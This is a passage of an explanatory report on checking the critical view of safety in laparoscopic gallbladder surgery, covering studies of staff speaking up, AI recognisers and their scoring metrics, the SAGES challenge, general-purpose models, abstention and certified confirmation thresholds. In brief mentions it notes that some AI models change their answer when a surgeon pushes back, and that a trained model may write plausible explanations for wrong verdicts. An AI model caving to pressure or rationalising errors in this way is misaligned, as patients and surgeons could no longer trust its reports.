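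In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. All the students had just learned the rule and faced the same mistake, so the difference came from a few sentences of conversation. Personality tests showed no difference between the groups that could explain the gap.

The participants were students in a simulation, and the error was very clear. An incomplete critical view is much easier to explain away, so the trial may overstate how often a real assistant would object, even to a friendly surgeon. But an experienced assistant might be more confident than a student.

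A similar experiment with anaesthetists gave a less clear result. In *Power and conflict (2015)*, 34 trainees handled a simulated airway emergency with a consultant who acted either strict or welcoming. The consultant made plainly wrong decisions, and the trainees had four opportunities to challenge them. Trainees in both groups challenged the consultant poorly. Their best challenges scored a median of 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the welcoming one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). With so few trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

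*Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) describes a simulation in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had explicitly refused one on religious grounds. Most of the anaesthesia trainees went along with the order, and most did not question it even when the team had a deliberately non-hierarchical structure.

Training doesn't reliably get people to speak up either. Oner, Fisher and Atallah (2018), in *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment*, found in a randomised trial that simulation training made no difference to how well maternity nurses spoke up. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, had a similarly disappointing result from a workshop. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority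 during an emergency*, found that anaesthesia residents who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who had general teamwork training. Practising the words for the particular situation seems to help.

All of this puts the burden on the junior person. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a study in which obstetricians acted out deliberate errors in front of their teams, criticises earlier research for placing that burden on juniors and neglecting how leaders keep people quiet. Trainees have reason to be wary. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety*, interviews with 25 surgical trainees found that public humiliation and tension around questioning were among the main obstacles to speaking freely. Murphy, in *To err is human. To speak up?*, reports that residents are much less likely to speak up about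 unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or fellow resident.

An AI has no career to protect, which is an advantage in this role. It could give the same answer to the head of the department as to a first-year resident. It could also make it easier for the assistant to object, because pointing at a screen that reads "cystic plate not visible" takes less courage than telling a surgeon that the dissection is incomplete. Nobody has shown that assistants would use it that way. The advantage disappears if the AI changes its answer when the surgeon pushes back, as some AI models do.

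### When the answer is no

Neither Haynes and colleagues nor Urbach and colleagues counted how often a team answered "no" to an item and stopped. Compliance figures record only that the team went through the list, so a team that said yes to everything without looking would score 100%. For many of the WHO items, a yes nearly every time is expected, because teams seldom have the wrong patient on the table. But the Tel Aviv experts found the critical view missing in about a quarter of operations, so a surgeon, assistant or AI that confirms it in almost all of them cannot be checking very well. A hospital that introduces an AI check should therefore track how often the AI withholds confirmation, and compare a sample of its answers with expert review.

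How easily people can say no depends partly on the consequences for them. If the anaesthetist realises at the time out that nobody has given the antibiotics, someone can give them in minutes, and no one has to admit to a serious mistake. This may be why the antibiotics item did so well in the WHO study. A surgeon who admits that the critical view is missing faces more dissection in a difficult area, a call to a colleague or a different operation from the one planned. If none of those is readily available, the surgeon is under considerable pressure to say yes.

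A hospital can make it easier to say no by agreeing in advance on what happens next, including whom the surgeon calls and when to switch to a bail-out procedure. The WHO items, as Haynes and colleagues list them, specify what the team should confirm but not what to do when it cannot. An AI check that only reported "not met" would also leave the next step undecided.

Whether an objection prevents a mistake also depends on who is holding the instrument. In Barzallo Salazar and colleagues' trial, the students had been told to make the cut themselves, so a student who refused prevented the mistake, at least for the moment. If an assistant who is only holding the camera objects, the surgeon can still make the cut, and the same is true when an AI gives advice on a screen.

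## How well can an AI tell whether the critical view has been reached?

The best AI systems judge whether the critical view has been reached almost as well as trained surgeons on clear video of an ordinary operation. Far fewer studies have tested them on inflamed or bleeding tissue, where the surgeon most needs a second opinion. The published scores are also easy to misread, partly because the experts who set the correct answers often disagree with each other.

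### From a video frame to three scores

Surgeons record whether each CVS condition holds in frames from past operations. Developers then train a model on those frames, adjusting it until its scores come close to the surgeons' answers. The trained model can then score new frames.

Toh, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CasCVS-Net*, describe a recogniser whose steps are easy to follow. For each frame, the model does four things:

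1. It turns the image into grids of numbers that capture edges, colours and textures at several scales.
2. It draws boxes around whatever resembles the gallbladder, cystic duct, cystic artery, cystic plate, hepatocystic triangle or a surgical instrument, and attaches a confidence to each box.
3. Using the boxes as hints, it labels every pixel as one of these six things or as background.
4. It collects the image features inside each labelled region, adds a summary of the whole frame, and calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each of the three conditions.

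Someone still has to choose a cut-off, such as 0.5, above which the system reports a condition as met.

The small structures are the hardest to find. Toh and colleagues used Endoscapes, a public set of videos from 201 gallbladder operations. On its test videos, detection programs score above 60 out of 100 for the gallbladder and instruments, but only 8 to 19 for the cystic plate and the triangle. The team's model therefore keeps boxes with a confidence as low as 10%, because a stricter threshold would discard the anatomy that matters most. The regions it marks as plate or triangle overlap with the true outlines by only 15% on average, compared with 47% across all labels.

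Toh and colleagues also built a version that ignored the marked regions when scoring the conditions. It lost only about a sixth of its performance, so much of the score must come from the general look of the frame. A model like this can probably give the right answer about the plate without locating it, which makes it hard to predict when the model will fail.

This model also analyses each frame separately, but surgeons are supposed to show the view from the front and from behind, and no single frame contains both. Some recognisers do take earlier frames into account, but the usual scoring methods give no credit for steady output. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) drew on 92 experts to compile common testing mistakes. In one of their examples, a program that flickers between right and wrong answers from frame to frame gets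 a higher accuracy score than a steadier one. A surgeon waiting to apply a clip would have little use for a program that switched between "met" and "not met" every second.

### What average precision and calibration measure

Researchers usually report a recogniser's performance as average precision. Suppose a model scores five frames, the triangle is clear in two of them, and those two have the highest and third-highest scores. Precision at each clear frame is the share of frames scored at least that high that are clear. It is 100% at the first clear frame (one out of one) and 67% at the second (two out of three). The average precision is the mean of these two figures, about 83%. It would be 100% if the two clear frames had the two highest scores.

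Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of a model's average precision scores on the three CVS conditions. An mAP of 69 does not mean that the model is right 69% of the time. A model that scored frames at random would get an average precision roughly equal to the percentage of frames that meet the condition, or about 12 for a condition met in 12% of frames.

Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could rank every frame perfectly and still give all of them scores above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would then confirm every dissection, including unfinished ones.

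A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the condition holds. Across a large number of frames scored 0.8, for example, the condition should hold in about 80%. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects calibration, is the average squared gap between the model's score and the right answer. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

### A thousand videos and thirteen teams

SAGES organised the largest test of recognisers so far, a competition described in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-four institutions in 24 countries helped to assemble 1,000 videos, each an excerpt covering the 90 seconds before the surgeon first clips the cystic duct or artery. Three surgeons, from a pool of 20 who had all passed an exam on the rating rules, independently rated each excerpt. They judged one frame every five seconds and stated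 their confidence in the excerpt as a whole on a scale from 0 to 1.

Teams trained their models on 700 of the videos, and the organisers kept the other 300 for the test. A model could use only the current frame and earlier ones, as it would have to during surgery. Thirteen teams submitted models.

On the main task, predicting the majority verdict of the three experts, a Stanford team called Farm came first with a mean average precision (mAP) of 69.1. An existing model that the organisers retrained for comparison reached 59.1. Farm's model did best on the cleared triangle (85), followed by the exposed plate (65) and the two structures (57). This is partly because high average precision is easier to reach for more common conditions, and the triangle was clear in about 24% of the labelled frames, while the other two conditions held in only 12–14%.

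Over the full 90 seconds, the experts found the triangle cleared in 600 of the 1,000 videos, two structures in 413 and the plate exposed in 395. In Veracruz and Sichuan, by contrast, surgeons met the two-structure condition more often than the others. Reviewers may differ in how strictly they read "two and only two".

To test how well the models performed across different kinds of operations, the organisers also scored each one on ten groups of test videos, chosen by features such as country, camera maker and use of a robot, and kept its second-worst result. The winning model, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an mAP of 68.8 on the whole test set and 59.1 by this measure. A hospital with unusual equipment or techniques should therefore expect worse performance than the overall score.

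The calibration results need careful reading because the organisers compared the models' scores with an average of three expert votes, not a plain yes or no. They counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and moved the vote towards 0.5 if the expert was unsure. If all three experts said yes with a confidence of 0.6, for example, the target was 0.8. The winning model, from Theator, the company behind the platform used in Tel Aviv, had a Brier score of 0.022, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.15 between the model's score and the target. The comparison model had a Brier score of 0.124.

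But two teams got Brier scores of 0.038 and 0.043, better than Farm's 0.058, with models that could barely tell met from unmet conditions. Their mAPs were 20 and 16, close to guessing. Most frames failed each condition and the experts were seldom certain, so a model could probably come close to most targets by giving nearly every frame the same cautious score. A low Brier score here is useful only alongside a high mAP, and Theator achieved both. The models' scores also reflect how confidently the experts voted, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the panel would accept the view. This matters when a designer chooses the cut-off for a confirmation.

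SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) describes the results more favorably than Alapatt and colleagues do. It states that over 40 teams took part and that the winner, Theator, reached about 96% concordance with the experts. Alapatt and colleagues report that 44 teams registered but only 13 submitted a model, and that Theator's model got all three conditions right in 75.6% of frames, which is hard to reconcile with SAGES's figure of 96%.

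### What counts as correct when experts disagree

The right answer in the challenge is whatever at least two of three surgeons said. As a comparison for the models, Alapatt and colleagues calculated the accuracy of an imaginary expert who always sides with the minority when the panel splits. This expert is right only when all three surgeons agree, so the calculation also shows that they were unanimous on all three conditions in 57% of the test frames.

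These surgeons had trained on the same written rules and passed the same exam, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from ignorance of the CVS. Their own confidence averaged only 0.58 on the test videos. Some frames are hard to judge because the triangle may be mostly clear, with a thin film of tissue that one surgeon would remove and another would leave.

Alapatt and colleagues take the large gap between the best models and the imaginary expert as a sign that the models are approaching expert level. That comparison is too easy because the imaginary expert is always in the minority, unlike any real surgeon. When the panel splits, two of its three surgeons are in the majority, so we can calculate how often an average panel member matched the majority. The table compares that rate with the rates for Farm's model and for a program that always answers "not met".

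| Share of frames matching the majority | Two structures | Triangle cleared | Plate exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not met" | about 88% | about 76% | about 86% |
| Farm's model | 90% | 89% | 92% |
| Average panel member | 92% | 91% | 94% |

The model comes within about two percentage points of the surgeons, whose figures are slightly inflated because each surgeon's own vote helped to form the majority. The claim that the models are approaching expert level is therefore sound for the easier frames included in the challenge. But on the two-structure condition, the model is also only about two points better than a program that doesn't use the video. The correct answer is nearly always no, so accuracy is a weak measure of the model's ability. The models' errors tended to be missed conditions that the experts had found, which in an operation would cause unnecessary refusals more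 often than false confirmations.

Disagreement among surgeons also limits how much better a model can get. If two surgeons accept a frame and one rejects it, a different panel of three might have rejected it, and a model that answers "not met" is wrong only because of which surgeons were on the panel. A model with 100% accuracy would have learned to predict who happened to be on the panel. On such frames, reporting that experts would probably disagree would be more informative than answering "met" or "not met", although a surgeon about to cut still needs to know whether to go ahead.

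### Recognisers in live operations

Mascagni, who also led the Strasbourg study of the five-second pause, was among the first to take this technology into the operating room. In 2022 he and his co-workers published DeepCVS, a model that assessed the three conditions from recorded video. Two years later they reported an early clinical evaluation of an AI that gave surgeons real-time feedback. Cosma and colleagues conclude that small studies of this sort have shown that the software can run during an operation, but that these studies often don't report delays, breakdowns or how often surgeons overrode the system.

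Two later studies each covered 40 planned operations. In one, the AI detected the critical view in every operation, and three surgeons who could not see its answers agreed each time. But this study contained no incomplete views, so a system that always confirmed the view would have scored just as well. In the other, the AI correctly identified 33 of 34 complete views and all six incomplete ones. Because there were only six incomplete views, the result is statistically compatible with a false confirmation rate as high as 46%. This study also took its correct answers from surgeons' reports, which proved unreliable in Tel Aviv.

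*Virtual eyes in the operating room* (2026), a TranSpread press release, describes a study of operations on 50 children in Argentina, aged 6 to 18. The hospital sent live video over Zoom to a second hospital 21 kilometres away, where a model trained on adult operations drew boxes around the cystic artery, the cystic duct, the cystic plate and the opening in the triangle. When all four appeared together, the model sounded an alert to tell the surgeon that the view was complete. Two expert surgeons who had not seen the AI's output agreed with it in all 50 operations, judging the view complete in 38 and incomplete in 12.

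That is a better test than 40 operations without a single incomplete view, and the developers had tuned the model to avoid false confirmations. Still, with 12 incomplete views, the true rate of false confirmation could be as high as 26%. The two surgeons' perfect agreement is also surprising, given how often trained experts disagreed in the SAGES challenge. Judging a whole operation may be easier than judging a single frame, or most of these operations may have been clear-cut. The rule also has a gap, because four boxes show that the expected structures are visible but not that nothing else enters the gallbladder.

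Surgeons have used another system, SurgSmart, for longer. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) reports that it was developed from 377 videos from 17 hospitals and used in three hospitals between May and October 2024. Its accuracy on the three conditions was 91%, 86% and 73%. Its macro-average F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet conditions, was only 0.72, 0.67 and 0.70. SurgSmart thus scored hardly better on this measure for the condition with 91% accuracy than for the one with 73%, again because one answer was much more common than the other. Surgeons achieved the complete view in just 4.33% of a related set of 431 SurgSmart videos that Cosma and colleagues cite.

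CVS scores rose in all three hospitals after they started using SurgSmart, and 15 of the 18 surgeons who used it improved. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention to the CVS, as in the Tel Aviv campaign.

### The operations missing from the tests

The SAGES organisers excluded every operation in which the surgeon switched to a bail-out procedure, and every video without 90 continuous seconds of clear view before clipping. Both exclusions make sense for a competition, since experts cannot fairly rate what they cannot see, but they remove many of the operations in which an AI should answer "not met" or "cannot tell". The experts had no "cannot tell" option either, so when unsure they could only answer yes or no and report low confidence.

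The live studies have similar gaps. Both 40-patient studies mainly covered planned operations. TranSpread notes that the children's system still needs testing on patients under five, severe inflammation and rare anatomy such as stray ducts and extra arteries. Cosma and colleagues found that studies across the field often excluded difficult cases or included too few to analyse separately. A study of one early system for finding landmarks excluded operations with bleeding or marked scarring.

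A few groups have studied inflammation and bleeding directly, on a small scale. One used 21 operations on acutely inflamed gallbladders to train a model to mark scar tissue. Another used AI to generate images of how bloody scenes might look without the blood, and its model then marked the anatomy better than a conventional one in a test on 99 images from 20 patients.

Performance also tends to fall when a model is used on video from a new hospital. Cosma and colleagues describe EndoDigest, a program that picks out the short stretch of video that should show the critical view. Its selection was good enough to assess the critical view in 91% of operations in the first test, but in only 75% when researchers tried the program on videos from four centres. Another model marked anatomy almost perfectly when its developers split individual images at random between training and testing, so that frames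 from the same operation could appear in both. It missed large parts of the anatomy when they tried it on images from elsewhere.

Because of these gaps, nobody knows the recognisers' error rate in difficult operations, and a hospital cannot assume that the figures from clear videos apply. The risk is greatest if the model gives a confident answer on an image unlike any in its training, since the surgeon would have no warning that the score was unreliable.

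### Can general-purpose models do the job?

The recognisers described so far were built for this one task. A vision-language model is a more general AI that takes in images and text and answers in words. It needs no special training on gallbladder operations, and a surgeon could ask it why it withheld confirmation.

*Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 791 Endoscapes frames. When asked directly whether each condition held, the models reached mAPs of 28 to 31. Specialised recognisers score in the 60s on the same collection. The paper then broke each condition into smaller checks developed with surgeons, such as whether the triangle is in view and whether a sheet of fat crosses it. The model answered each check, and a fixed formula combined the answers into a score. With this method and four worked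 examples, the models reached 34 to 37.

All three models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do. *How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026) describes a more recent set of tests of general-purpose models on seven surgical tasks, including the critical view.

Which checks the models got wrong may matter more than their scores. They were reliable on checks of the picture itself, such as whether an instrument blocked the view, but much less reliable on checks of the anatomy. This suggests that a general model could decide whether the video is good enough to judge, while a specialised recogniser judges the dissection. You et al. did not test this combination.

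Their scoring formula would be risky in an operation, however. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered that fat remained in the triangle and that a continuous sheet of tissue crossed it. Either answer, if true, should be enough for "not met". But the model also answered that the triangle was in view, the camera angle was good, no instrument was in the way and some liver was visible behind. These favourable answers added up to 0.6, so the system reported the condition as met. The experts had also judged it met, so the result was correct and the model's two objections were wrong. The result would have been the same if the objections had been right. The method also counts "uncertain" as "no", which is cautious but means the surgeon can't tell whether the dissection is unfinished or the lens is dirty.

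In *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment*, Xu, Luo and Chen (2026) combined general and specialised models in a system called ReasonCVS. The system first marks the anatomy with a program they trained on surgical images, and records how the structures lie relative to one another. Vision-language models then check individual parts of each condition and output confidence levels. Finally, a language model weighs the results and writes an explanation. ReasonCVS reached an mAP of 68.1 on Endoscapes, compared with 67.2 for Toh and colleagues' model and 60.5 for DeepCVS.

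Each part of the system contributed to this result. A basic version scored 43.6. Adding the map of the anatomy raised it to 54.2, the separate checks to 60.3, and the trained language model to 68.1. General models evidently do much better when another program finds the anatomy for them first.

The system's written explanations are less reassuring than they look. Xu and colleagues gave another AI, Gemini 3 Pro, the evidence and the correct answer, and had it write reasoning that connected them. They then trained the final language model to imitate this reasoning. This teaches the model to write a plausible case for a verdict, and it might do so equally well when the verdict is wrong. One surgeon rated explanations for 30 samples and mostly gave them 4 or 5 out of 5 for clinical reasonableness. These ratings show that the explanations read well to a surgeon, but not that a surgeon could use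 them to spot the system's mistakes.

Li, Srivastav and colleagues (2026), in *SurgTEMP*, trained a model on about 32,000 questions and answers about gallbladder operations, so that a user can ask whether the triangle condition has been achieved and why. The model works from stretches of video instead of single frames. A system that can discuss its verdict is easier to question, but it might also change that verdict when the surgeon objects, which an ordinary recogniser would not do.

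### How rarely language models abstain

A language model that delivers the verdict also needs to recognise when it cannot tell. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* by removing key details from written medical exam questions and adding an option to abstain. Human reviewers then judged whether abstaining was the right choice on a sample of the questions. When the model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should.

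The sample may have been tiny, since the published percentages fit a set of 49 questions. If so, abstaining was the right choice on 38 of them (78%), and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly (71%). A model that abstained at random would, on average, have been right slightly more often when it abstained. The result is decent evidence that the model seldom abstained, but it provides no evidence that the model could tell when it should abstain.

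Machcha and colleagues found a similar weakness in the models they tested. Giving models the option to abstain made most of them less certain of their answers, and had a much bigger effect than removing the information they needed. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and asking models to reason step by step made little difference. These were text questions, and a model might behave differently with a smoke-filled image. But the findings suggest that a designer should offer "cannot tell" as an explicit answer and test the system on videos where that answer is correct. The designer could also leave the decision to a fixed rule outside the language model.

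### Have recognisers prevented any injuries?

Cosma and colleagues sorted 39 reports on AI for gallbladder surgery by how far each had progressed towards routine use:

| Furthest stage reached | Reports |
|---|---|
| Early tests on recorded images or video | 5 |
| Tests on separate operations from the developers' own data | 19 |
| Tests on later operations or other hospitals | 8 |
| Trials during live operations | 6 |
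| Monitoring after hospitals adopted the system | 1 |

None of the 39 reports showed fewer injuries. The only report on a system in regular use, SurgSmart, measured the quality of the dissection. The evidence is also narrower than the number of reports suggests, because several come from the same research groups and reuse the same videos.

Way and colleagues found that 97% of the injuries they studied began with a visual illusion. They did not measure how many the CVS would have prevented, but Alapatt and colleagues cite them when writing that the CVS is known to prevent over 97% of major injuries when surgeons do it properly. The likely benefit of an AI that checks the view is therefore much less certain than this claim implies.

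For now, Cosma and colleagues consider the technology suitable for documentation, teaching and reviewing videos after surgery, and call for more research before surgeons rely on it during operations. They found no study that randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to surgery with or without an AI and compared patient outcomes.

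## When should the AI withhold its confirmation?

An AI that checks the critical view can mistakenly confirm an incomplete view or withhold confirmation from a complete one. For a given recogniser, a stricter cut-off makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to avoid one false confirmation.

### What each mistake costs

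Let p be the probability that the CVS holds, F the cost of a false confirmation and W the cost of a needless withholding. If the AI confirms, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it withholds, the expected cost is p × W. Confirming costs no more than withholding when

(1 − p) × F ≤ p × W, which rearranges to p ≥ F / (F + W).

The threshold for confirming depends only on how harmful a false confirmation is relative to a needless withholding. If they are equally harmful, the AI should confirm once p, the probability that the checkpoint has been met, reaches 0.5. If a false confirmation is twenty times as harmful, p must reach 20/21, or about 0.95.

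Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide on treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with W and H with F gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

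The ratio of twenty is only an illustration. A rough calculation shows how much the real ratio depends on what the surgeon does after a refusal. *Routine versus selective intraoperative cholangiography during cholecystectomy* (Rystedt, Wiss and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a major bile duct injury discovered after surgery costs €42,800 in Sweden. It scores these patients' quality of life at 0.67, where 1 is perfect health, compared with 0.9 for patients without an injury. Over ten years, the difference adds up to 2.3 years of perfect health. Health systems will pay roughly €25,000 to €80,000 to gain one such year, so the full cost of an injury is about €100,000 to €227,000.

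But most incomplete views lead to no harm. At the usual injury rate, operations like those in Tel Aviv would produce about three major injuries for every 258 incomplete views. If every false confirmation carried that risk, one would cost between €1,200 and €2,600 on average.

If the AI withholds confirmation needlessly, the surgeon might take an unplanned X-ray of the ducts, which Rystedt and colleagues estimate takes 25 minutes and costs €520. F is then two to five times W, and the AI should confirm once p reaches a threshold between 0.69 and 0.84. If the surgeon instead spends two minutes wiping the lens and looking again, W is around €40 and the threshold rises above 0.96. F is twenty times W when the delay is three to six minutes.

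These figures leave out deaths and the risk that unnecessary further dissection will damage a duct. They also assume that the surgeon goes ahead because of the confirmation. If the surgeon would have cut anyway, a false confirmation does less harm. The answer also depends on whose losses are counted, since the patient bears most of F while the surgeon and hospital bear much of W. A surgical team that set the ratio by how much the refusals annoyed it would set it too low.

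### Telling "not met" from "cannot tell"

The cost rule settles when to confirm, but a surgeon also needs to know why the AI has withheld confirmation. A rule that Chow published in 1970 lets a program abstain as well as answer yes or no. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which abstaining costs c and an error costs 1. The program answers yes if p is above 1 − c, no if p is below c, and abstains in between. With c at 0.05, the AI would answer "met" above 0.95, "not met" below 0.05 and "cannot tell" in between. For the critical view, the lower cut-off could be well above 0.05, because a mistaken "not met" usually does much less harm than a mistaken "met".

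But p alone does not show why the AI is unsure. A probability of 0.5 could come from a clear image of a borderline dissection or from an image obscured by smoke. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for abstaining, ambiguity and novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines a case as ambiguous if the correct label is unclear for cases of that sort, and as novel if the program had little or no training data like it. For example, a thin film of tissue across the triangle is ambiguous, while a stray duct of a kind absent from the training videos is novel.

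Novelty is the more dangerous of the two, because the recogniser may still give an unfamiliar image a score of 0.98, which no cut-off would catch. The system therefore needs a separate check before the score. Cosma and colleagues recommend that systems test for poor image quality and for images unlike their training data, and suppress their output if the video is unsuitable. The system would then answer "cannot tell", whatever the score. They add that surgeons should rely on their ordinary judgment in such cases and never take a missing or uncertain output as a sign of safety.

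When the AI answers "cannot tell", it should also give the reason, because the surgeon's next step depends on it. If smoke is blocking the view, the surgeon can look again when it clears, within seconds. If the anatomy is unfamiliar, waiting won't help, so the surgeon needs an X-ray or a colleague's help.

General-purpose vision-language models are not yet reliable enough to do this check alone. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested such models on spatial questions, some of them unanswerable because something blocked the view. Some models abstained often, but frequently on answerable questions. Others rarely abstained and missed most of the unanswerable ones. No model both caught more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right in more than 55% of its abstentions.

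### Setting the cut-off from past operations

Chow's rule also assumes that the program has an exact value for p, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A recogniser's score is only a rough estimate of p. Designers can instead use past operations to choose a cut-off that keeps false confirmations below a set rate. The usual method is conformal calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that such methods control the error rate however good or bad the underlying model is. With a bad model, the program confirms very few checkpoints. The main requirement is that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

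Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tried this on the SAGES challenge videos and found a serious weakness in it. All three work for Xiangshu MedTech, a company in Hangzhou, and Xiang is also at Vanderbilt University. Their system works through the 90 seconds before the first clip as follows:

1. Once a second, a recogniser scores each of the three conditions between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores together. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 give a combined score of 0.49, so one weak condition pulls the whole result down.
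2. The system takes the lowest combined score from the last three seconds. If the scores were 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, it uses 0.4, so a single lucky frame cannot trigger a confirmation.
3. The system confirms the view the first time this three-second minimum reaches the cut-off.

Whether the system ever confirms a video therefore depends on the highest three-second minimum in it.

Xiang and colleagues set the cut-off using the 700 training videos from the challenge. They counted a video as sufficient if, for each condition, at least two of the video's three experts judged that the condition was met. That left 495 insufficient videos. The standard method ranks these by their highest three-second minimum and sets the cut-off at the 447th-lowest value. The top 48, or just under 10%, would get a false confirmation. For a new insufficient video from the same source, the chance of a false confirmation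 is at most 10% on average.

### Why the errors gather on disputed cases

In 135 of the 495 insufficient videos, the disputed cases, one of the three experts had accepted all three conditions. In the other 360, the clear cases, no expert had. Xiang and colleagues tested the standard rule on training videos they had not used to set the cut-off. It falsely confirmed 28 of the 135 disputed cases (21%) and 21 of the 360 clear ones (6%), for a total of 49 out of 495, almost exactly the promised 10%. But in a disputed case, a surgeon who had been told the risk was 10% would face about twice that, and would have no way of knowing the case was disputed.

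The reason lies in how panels produce the labels. Suppose that 20 experts could have rated a video, and that a panel is three of them drawn at random. The number of experts in the pool who would accept the view then determines how the panel is likely to vote:

| Experts who would accept | No panel member accepts | One accepts | Two or three accept | If the panel rejects it, chance that the case is disputed |
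|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 72% | 27% | 2% | 27% |
| 8 of 20 | 19% | 46% | 34% | 71% |
| 14 of 20 | 2% | 18% | 80% | 91% |

More support in the pool makes a video more likely to be sufficient and more likely to be disputed if the panel rejects it.

An ideal recogniser would know exactly how many of the 20 experts would accept each video. To find as many sufficient videos as possible within the 10% limit, it should confirm those with the most support first and work downwards. The insufficient videos it confirms would then also be those with the most support, and these are mostly disputed. Xiang and colleagues prove more generally that, among all rules with the same average rate of false confirmation, the one that finds the largest number of sufficient videos also falsely confirms the largest number of disputed ones.

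Their second theorem concerns recognisers that fall short of the ideal because of random noise. As the noise shrinks, the recogniser finds as many or more of the sufficient videos. But its false confirmations also shift from clear cases to disputed ones, because the 10% limit fixes their total. Given the training set's proportions of clear and disputed cases, if the false-confirmation rate fell from 6% to 3% among clear cases, it could rise from 21% to 29% among disputed ones. In the statistical model that Xiang and colleagues fitted to the experts' votes, an ideal recogniser would falsely confirm 30% of disputed cases.

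The proofs are sound given their assumptions, but there is little evidence that real recognisers behave this way. Across 11 models that Xiang and colleagues built, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed cases, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the models shared training data and the uncertainty range runs from just below zero to 0.92. Seven recognisers tested on the Endoscapes videos showed a similar pattern, but that set has only 20 disputed cases, 18 of them from one lenient rater. In the final test, the less accurate of two models confirmed more disputed cases. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares noisier and less noisy versions of the same ideal recogniser, but it shows that a hospital could not predict the problem from accuracy alone.

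### Certified confirmation

Xiang and colleagues address this by limiting the error rate among disputed cases directly. Their rule, certified confirmation, builds on a general method from *Learn then Test* (2021). It aims to ensure, with 90% confidence, that false confirmations stay at or below 10% in several groups at once: all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, and the insufficient videos from each of three equipment makers and three countries.

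The rule puts the same limit on premature confirmations, in which the system confirms a sufficient video before most of the experts could see the full view. Confirming early is risky because a surgeon who seems about to finish the dissection may still stop short. Xiang and colleagues added this limit after one of their experimental models learned to anticipate the critical view. Under the standard rule, that model confirmed 18% of sufficient videos too early, compared with 8% for a simpler model.

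The procedure starts with a very strict cut-off and loosens it step by step. At each step, it counts the errors in each group and calculates the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true error rate were 10%. If that probability is above 10% for any group, the procedure stops and keeps the previous cut-off. With 135 disputed cases, for example, eight errors are acceptable because the probability is about 7%, but nine are too many because it rises to 12%. In this example, the error rate on past cases must therefore be about 6% or lower to support a 10% limit on future cases.

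This also sets a minimum size for each group. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.9 to the power of 21, or 10.9%, in 21 cases and 9.8% in 22. So with fewer than 22 cases, even a perfect record cannot show at this confidence level that the error rate is below 10%, and if any group is smaller than that, the rule never confirms. A 5% limit needs 45 cases and a 1% limit needs 230. The SAGES training set has enough disputed cases for the 5% limit but not the 1% limit, and the 20 in Endoscapes are too few even for 10%. The method cannot be used with datasets that publish only the majority verdict, because they don't show which cases were disputed.

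During an operation, certified confirmation is just a higher cut-off, which has to be the same for every patient because no panel has voted on the operation in progress. Xiang and colleagues tried to raise the cut-off only for disputed cases by training a model to predict when experts would disagree, but its predictions were poor and the resulting rule found fewer sufficient videos. Their certification method adds a way to work out how high the cut-off needs to be. A conventional cut-off of 0.5 would have falsely confirmed 15% of the disputed training cases with their main model and 27% with a second one.

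### The test on 300 videos

For the final test, Xiang and colleagues fixed their models, cut-offs and analysis plan before downloading the experts' verdicts on the 300 SAGES test videos, and they ran the test once. The main model gave these results:

| Videos confirmed | Standard rule | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed (39) | 8 (21%) | 2 (5%) |
| Clear insufficient (199) | 17 (9%) | 5 (3%) |
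| Sufficient, on time (62) | 22 (35%) | 6 (10%) |
| Sufficient, too early (same 62) | 7 (11%) | 2 (3%) |
| All confirmations | 54 | 15 |

The certified rule gave far fewer false confirmations, but it also confirmed far fewer of the complete views. A surgeon who had done everything right would get a timely confirmation about one time in ten.

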